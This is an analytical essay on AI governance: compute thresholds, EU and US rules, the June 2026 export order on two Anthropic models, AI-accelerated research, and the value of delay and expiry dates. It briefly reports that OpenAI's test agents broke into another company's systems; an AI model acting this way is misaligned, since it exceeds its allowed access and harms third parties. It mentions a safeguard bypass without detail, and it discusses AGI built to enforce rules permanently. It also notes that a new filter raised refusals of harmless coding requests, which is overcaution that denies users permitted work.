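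Both numbers are still useful for deciding whom to examine first. A developer can estimate how much computation training will use before it begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Very small developers know that the rules do not apply to them. EU officials treat 10²⁵ as a starting point, since the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk and can change the threshold.

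The FRONTIER Act is less flexible. If Congress passed this version, a Commerce Department official would have to review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms, but could only raise it. The official could therefore respond to cheaper computing, which is a good reason to raise the threshold, but not to better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. Lowering it would take another act of Congress.

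### Rules that are hardening, and rules that are not

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties under EU rules since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from them and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. By Pierson's argument about learning and set-up costs, companies that have reorganised their testing around the code have some reason to defend it.

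Audits could create a stronger interest group. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would need an independent audit every year, and the government would license private organisations to assess the very largest. Those organisations would employ specialists and depend on fees, much like the European testing bodies that Stix expected. But the bill would let officials revoke a licence if new technology made an organisation's methods obsolete, so an outdated test would be less likely to survive just because people earn a living from it.

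Other commitments have changed quickly. The EU amended the AI Act days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendment delayed them to December 2027 and August 2028 and added new bans, including one on AI-generated intimate imagery. A company that had prepared for the original date gained nothing from being early, and may prepare more slowly next time.

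In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. It dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. The promise was easy to keep while Anthropic's models were far from dangerous, but it became harder to keep as the models improved and competitors kept developing theirs.

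In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Nobody can enforce it in court, so, like the 2016 declaration on armed drones, it depends on the signatories' continued interest.

Rules that require developers to publish and report information have lasted better than rules that require them to stop. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which the leading ones were largely doing already. Developers can revise the framework if they publish their reasons within 30 days. The duty to have a safety policy may therefore become permanent while companies keep changing the policy's contents.

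### Will Washington override the states?

Congress could end the state laws by pre-empting them, that is, by passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would displace a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law.

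In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law that would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Industry, labour and civil society groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

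On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build AI models with little human involvement.

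The change followed elections in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will have at least 259 seats in the House but only 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes and overriding a veto takes two-thirds. A federal law would therefore need Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature. Until one passes, state laws stand unless a court strikes them down.

Industry groups still want a single national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that pre-empting state laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

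At a debate on 1 December, the association's president, Matt Schruers, said that inconsistent state rules burden small companies most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states are testing approaches Congress could later use, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal floor would probably give California's framework more influence, because a developer would have to meet the strictest large state's rules and might then follow them everywhere.

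### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The strongest American intervention came from the export regulations. The executive order on advanced AI and security that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 only invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Officials could have access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners did, down from 90 in a May draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out any mandatory licence for new models.

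Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic.

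Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A rule aimed at foreigners applied to the whole world because the company could not separate its customers by nationality, an unexpected example of Bradford's last condition.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's reply that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

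Anthropic later reported that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack demonstration. If that is right, the order kept foreign users from a capability they could get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and stood to gain a great deal from the result, and the government has not published its evidence.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests from programmers.

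### Was access an export?

The department's legal case was weak in several places. The department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied the order to every foreign national, including civilians from countries such as Canada. It also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

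Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export, but a Fable user never receives the technology, only answers from a model whose weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that using software remotely was not an export. The November rule on rented chips faces the same objection, which Congress could remove by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

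The government could argue that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Although that is also possible with effort, the regulations don't treat releasing the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But the department restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

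No court has decided whether the department's power is lawful. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which probably removed most of the reason for a ruling. The department can therefore still threaten to use the power, and companies don't know whether a court would uphold it.

### Did the order begin a system of government approval?

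When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government. Before broadly releasing a model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, it would give officials access to test the model and its safeguards. It would also quickly report serious bypasses and misuse, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

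Some of these commitments continue testing that Anthropic had done with the government for almost two years. None gives officials a veto, but officials acted as though they had one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

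A developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best models on a Friday evening has good reason to accept such a request. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, argues that the order was the mandatory approval the president had ruled out ten days earlier, with even less process than the voluntary scheme. That seems right about the order's effect, but the practice may not last, because the government used it against one company for less than three weeks and has published no criteria for using it again.

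The chip controls are a closer precedent than the commitments. The department often imposes licence requirements through private letters to individual companies, and in August 2022 it sent one to Nvidia about its best AI chips. Six weeks later it published the general controls that, after many changes, still apply. Mayer Brown suggests that officials could do the same with models by publishing the technical features that worry them. Companies would find a published rule easier to plan around and to challenge.

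Congress may choose a different procedure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the FRONTIER Act would create the only federal route for restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That would replace improvised export letters with a power that has defined limits. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. Early government testing looks likely to continue, since the largest developers already accept it and officials want it. A general power to approve releases would need legislation, and after the June order, companies might prefer legislation to another letter.

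### Does regulating first bring an advantage?

Some supporters of early regulation say that it also helps a country's industry. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, attract investment and push companies to innovate, and he says that environmental standards created the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. But both companies also received generous government support, and BYD grew up in a protected Chinese market, which weakens the example. A review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which Abiri cites, found that environmental rules encouraged innovation in cleaner technology but generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is stronger evidence that regulation does little harm to competitiveness than that it gives a country an advantage.

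Opponents argue that strict rules help rivals get ahead. Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The effects of the EU's 2018 privacy law lend some support to this concern. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. Janßen and colleagues thought the fall in new apps mattered more, because nobody can predict which ones will succeed.

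However, app makers are mostly small, and the American AI laws exempt small developers from their main duties. A company that spends billions of dollars on training can afford to publish a framework and report incidents, so the effect on the leading companies is probably slight. Stricter duties or long delays before each release could change that.

Europe is the clearest example of setting norms without gaining a strategic advantage. Its rules influence how American companies test and document their models, but it still has few leading developers of its own. The AI Act probably did not cause this, since Europe had less investment and computing power before the act existed. But writing the rules early has not done much to close the gap either.

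The clearest setback so far came from a sudden order that, for eighteen days in June, kept customers outside the United States from using two American models they had begun to build into their products. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to identify every system that relied on the models and to prepare for similar controls on other models. Such plans can include a Chinese model that anyone can download and no government can switch off. The order gave customers a reason to move to such a model, but it is not known how many did.

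## How should governments decide when AI may harden their rules or outrun them?

People who expect AI to advance quickly disagree about how long early decisions will matter. Some think today's choices will become far harder to undo, because a small lead could grow quickly once AI speeds up AI research, and because AI systems could enforce their makers' wishes for very long periods. Others expect AI to change so much that any specific rule written now will be useless within a few years. Both views may be right about different decisions, since a number in a regulation can go out of date quickly but a choice about who controls a powerful system may last much longer.

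### How AI could make a decision permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let a government preserve its institutions indefinitely. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the steps in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his example, a government with no serious rival wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution and gives it control of the machines that do most police and military work. The government stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident can destroy it. As the working systems learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

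No earlier ruler could keep rules in place indefinitely, because rulers die, their successors want other things, and officials misread or ignore instructions. MacAskill argues that society could still settle into a permanent state, even though almost everything in history has changed sooner or later, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He is not confident that this will happen, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

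In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that permanent control would require one power to impose its will everywhere. He sees only one plausible route to this in MacAskill's argument, a single AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to catch up, and he doubts it will happen. Forethought's essay partly answers his objection, since a single country could entrench its constitution at home, and two countries could have AGIs enforce a treaty. But a country that doesn't dominate the world can still lose a war, and each party to the treaty would have to verify what the other's AGIs were built to do, which nobody can yet do reliably.

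Nobody today could build an AI that a government could trust to enforce a constitution, because developers cannot keep their own AI agents within bounds. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

### How fast is AI research speeding up?

A growing lead is a more immediate possibility, because it requires only that AI helps its developers build better AI. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation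 did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but this estimate is very uncertain.

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. METR also warned that its own measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress.

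Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the work while preparing to sell shares at a valuation it hoped would reach $1.4 trillion, and that METR has close ties to the industry. These are good reasons for caution, although METR's findings also cast doubt on one of Anthropic's own safety assessments.

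OpenAI's figures point in the same direction but come from the company itself. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents completed alone rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. People still set research priorities and judge the results, according to the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published in November.

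Faster progress may not sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. In the paper's basic model, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms affects the rate of discovery in two ways. It directly changes how quickly researchers find further improvements, and it makes AI more capable, which helps with the search. If together these effects raise the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent, progress keeps accelerating. If they raise it by less, growth slows unless the AI company adds researchers or chips.

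Suppose the direct effect is 0.3 per cent. The better algorithms also raise AI capabilities by 0.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capabilities raises the rate of discovery by 0.8 per cent. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so growth slows. If AI were twice as useful in research, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the model to real data, using an index from Epoch AI to measure capabilities. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9 per cent, though it was rising. Nobody has yet shown that a self-sustaining acceleration is under way. The estimate dates from September, before METR reported, but METR's findings do not overturn this conclusion, because Anthropic was still adding computing power.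 METR saw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that judgement.

A faster pace also does not guarantee a growing lead. Since 2023, Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. Suppose a follower is that far behind when the leader doubles its pace. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the follower 12, so the gap has grown to 19 months of progress. But if the follower doubles its own pace after six months, it makes 18 months of progress in the year and the gap is 13. At its new pace, the follower can cover that in six and a half months, so it is no further behind in time than before.

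The lead therefore compounds only if the leader can keep its methods secret. Anthropic evidently thinks others could copy its methods. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the redactions partly by saying that details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Rules that fall behind

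Anthropic's voluntary safety policy shows how quickly a rule can fall behind. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company set a line at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by then. In August 2026 it said it had not reached the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

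By November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but the best estimates leave room for doubt. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate, just short of the threshold of two years' progress in one. So even a threshold set at a sensible level can fail, because nobody can tell whether a company has reached it.

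Forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes Cotra, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Much of the evidence for the acceleration came from three models that Anthropic had trained since the summer but not released. A regulator who looked only at public models would have had a weaker case that progress had accelerated, and a law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered any of the three.

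Better algorithms also make compute thresholds obsolete. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that fixed risk categories also fail because companies redesign products to fit them. He offers no data, but Nvidia did this by designing chips to fall just inside successive export limits.

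An obsolete rule can stay in force, as the satellite controls did, or have effects that outlast it, as the encryption limits did. A government could therefore have AI rules that are both out of date and hard to remove. Politics may also overturn the rules before the technology makes them obsolete. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could itself cause sudden social conflict, a break he calls a "social singularity".

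### What is waiting worth?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Waiting keeps both choices open, because a government can't restore a wilderness after building on it. They showed that comparing expected costs and benefits makes building look too attractive, because the comparison leaves out the option value lost by building, which here is the chance to use what people learn in the meantime. Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year.

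Suppose a government is considering a strict licensing system for AI models. There is a 60 per cent chance that the system will suit the technology and be worth 100. Otherwise the government will lose 80. Committing now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 on average. If the government waits until it knows whether the system suits the technology, it can adopt the system only if it does. The delay reduces the gain to 85, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 85 = 51 on average.

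| Situation | Commit now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals which case holds | 28 | 51 |
| As above, but a rival's move cuts the later gain to 40 | 28 | 24 |
| As in the first row, but leaving a bad system costs only 20 | 52 | 51 |
| Waiting reveals nothing, and the government commits later anyway | 28 | 19 |

With the original figures, committing now beats waiting only if the government is more than 84 per cent sure of the system. But if a rival country's standard spreads while the government waits, and reduces the later gain below about 47, the government should commit now. People who believe in a growing lead think AI is in this position, so the decision on when to act depends partly on the evidence about whether followers can catch up.

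Acting early is also more attractive when a bad system is easy to leave. If leaving means a loss of 20 instead of 80, committing is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, slightly more than waiting. In this example, committing is better whenever the loss from leaving is less than 22.5.

A government that waits to set AI rules while companies keep the evidence to themselves bears the risks of delay without learning anything that would improve its later decisions. Reporting requirements are therefore among the safest early rules, since legislators can repeal them easily and use the information in later decisions. OpenAI itself says AI companies should have to report publicly on how much AI is speeding up their research.

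Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model, governments cannot recall the copies by passing a law later, so temporarily limiting the release of the most dangerous models could leave them more options than having no rule. If the models turned out to be harmless, the limit would have delayed their release unnecessarily.

Governments could also try to gain time by slowing AI down. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. A country that slows down alone risks being overtaken. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill is somewhat hopeful that the United States and China could slow down together, because leaders of both would fear the upheaval and each country could probably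 tell if the other cheated. But he expects laws against faster software progress to be hard to enforce.

### Do expiry dates and reviews work?

An expiry date makes a rule easier to drop because its supporters have to win a new vote to keep it. It also counters inattention, which Freitas-Groff thought kept many old state laws in force. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions lapse unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to end after 19 years, roughly the time it would take, by his calculation from mortality tables, for half the adults alive at any moment to die.

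Those periods are far too long for a technical rule about AI. If the whole industry doubled its speed, a five-year law would span what used to be ten years of progress. MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation, so that faster progress would end it sooner. Somebody would have to measure the computation, and companies would dispute the count.

In practice, legislators often renew what was meant to be temporary. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave 16 surveillance provisions an end date in 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The other two needed repeated renewal, which gave critics some leverage. At a deadline in June 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which Edward Snowden had revealed two years earlier. Congress let the remaining provisions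 lapse in 2020 after the House, the Senate and the president failed to agree on terms.

American states have tried expiry dates on a larger scale. In 1976 Colorado began closing agencies automatically unless legislators voted to keep them, and about 35 states had followed by the early 1980s. Many later suspended or abandoned these agency reviews, which took up a lot of legislators' time and mostly closed small agencies. Expiry dates are therefore more useful for making governments renegotiate a rule than for ending it. Governments may also evade them, as presidents did when they used emergency powers to continue export controls after 2001.

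However, temporary terms can help start an agreement. Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network, began in 1964 under interim agreements. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join an American-led project. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and those terms took effect in 1973. The American share had started at about 61 per cent, but the new terms capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. The United States thus gave up much of its early control on a schedule it had accepted at the start.

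Scheduled reviews work best when the reviewers can change the rule. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. The treaty required regular scientific assessments and let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, without a new treaty for every government to ratify. By 1992 the members had agreed that rich countries would almost entirely stop producing those chemicals by 1996. The deadlocked review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot tighten that treaty's rules in this way. AI companies might resist such a procedure more than chemical producers did, because substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals were becoming available and some large producers expected to profit from them.

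The United States has used an adjustable computing threshold before. In 1996 it let companies sell computers to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China without a licence if the machines performed no more than 7,000 million theoretical operations a second. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 million, about 27 times higher, because ordinary business machines kept overtaking it. Congress slowed the increases in 1997 by requiring officials to wait 180 days before each one took effect, then cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. The limit only ever rose, and it was a poor measure of the computing power buyers could assemble. In December 2000 Congress's auditors judged the controls ineffective, partly because buyers could link several permitted computers together.

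An agency can avoid some of these problems if it has the staff to measure AI well and the power to change the test as well as the number. Stix lists analysis as one of four roles an AI institution could take, along with coordinating, developing and investigating. A permanent analytical body could remain useful while its rules changed. But she warns that institutions find it hard to move away from the procedures they started with.

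Governments can apply the same idea to subsidies by paying them in stages. If a government promises $10 billion for a chip plant in five equal instalments and cancels after the first, it loses $2 billion. Germany lost less than that on Intel's cancelled Magdeburg plant. But staged payments leave the company with more of the risk, so it may ask for a larger subsidy or build somewhere else.

### Why investors and treaty partners want firm promises

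James Madison raised this objection in his reply to Jefferson in 1790. If laws lapsed every 19 years, he wrote, property that depended on them would lose its value as the date approached, and people would stop making long-term investments. The American tax credit for wind power supports his argument. Congress let it expire at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, renewing it each time, and new installations fell by 73 to 93 per cent in the following years. Some of the fall was only a change in timing, because developers hurried to finish before each deadline. Still, manufacturers had little reason to build turbine factories for a market that might disappear every second year.

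In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government may do better if it cannot easily change its mind. A government encourages invention by promising patents, but once an invention exists, the government could help consumers by cancelling the patent. Inventors who expect this will not invest. In the licensing example, an easy exit raises the value of committing from 28 to 52, but only if companies and partners invest as much as they would under a firm promise. If their doubts reduce the gain in the good case from 100 to 90, committing is worth 46, and waiting is better again. The flexible rule still beats the rigid one unless that gain falls below 60.

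In 2007 Spain guaranteed solar plants high prices for 25 years, and investors built far more plants than the government had planned. Between 2010 and 2013 the government cut the payments, even to plants already running. Investors brought about fifty arbitration cases and won awards of more than €1 billion. From 2000 Germany guaranteed each new renewable plant a fixed price for 20 years, but lowered the price for later plants as costs fell. This let the government adjust its policy without breaking its promises to investors, although consumers went on paying for the expensive early plants.

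AI rules could follow the German example. A government could promise that a model approved under today's tests will keep its approval for a fixed period, even if the tests for new models change. That would suit a company that has spent heavily on compliance. But an approved model could later prove dangerous, so the promise would need an exception for new evidence of serious harm, and companies would want to know who decides when the exception applies.

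Treaty partners need assurance that others will stay, because a country that dismantles a weapons programme or slows its AI research may be unable to recover quickly if they leave a year later. Yet a permanent commitment can deter governments from joining. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany objected, so it began with a limited term. The treaty is now permanent, but any member can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

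An AGI that enforced a treaty would give partners the firmest assurance, since no later government could break the treaty. It would also remove the easy exit that makes an early commitment safe. In the licensing example, a government that could never leave a bad system might lose far more than 80. The parties to such a treaty would have to build an end date into the AGI's goals before switching it on.
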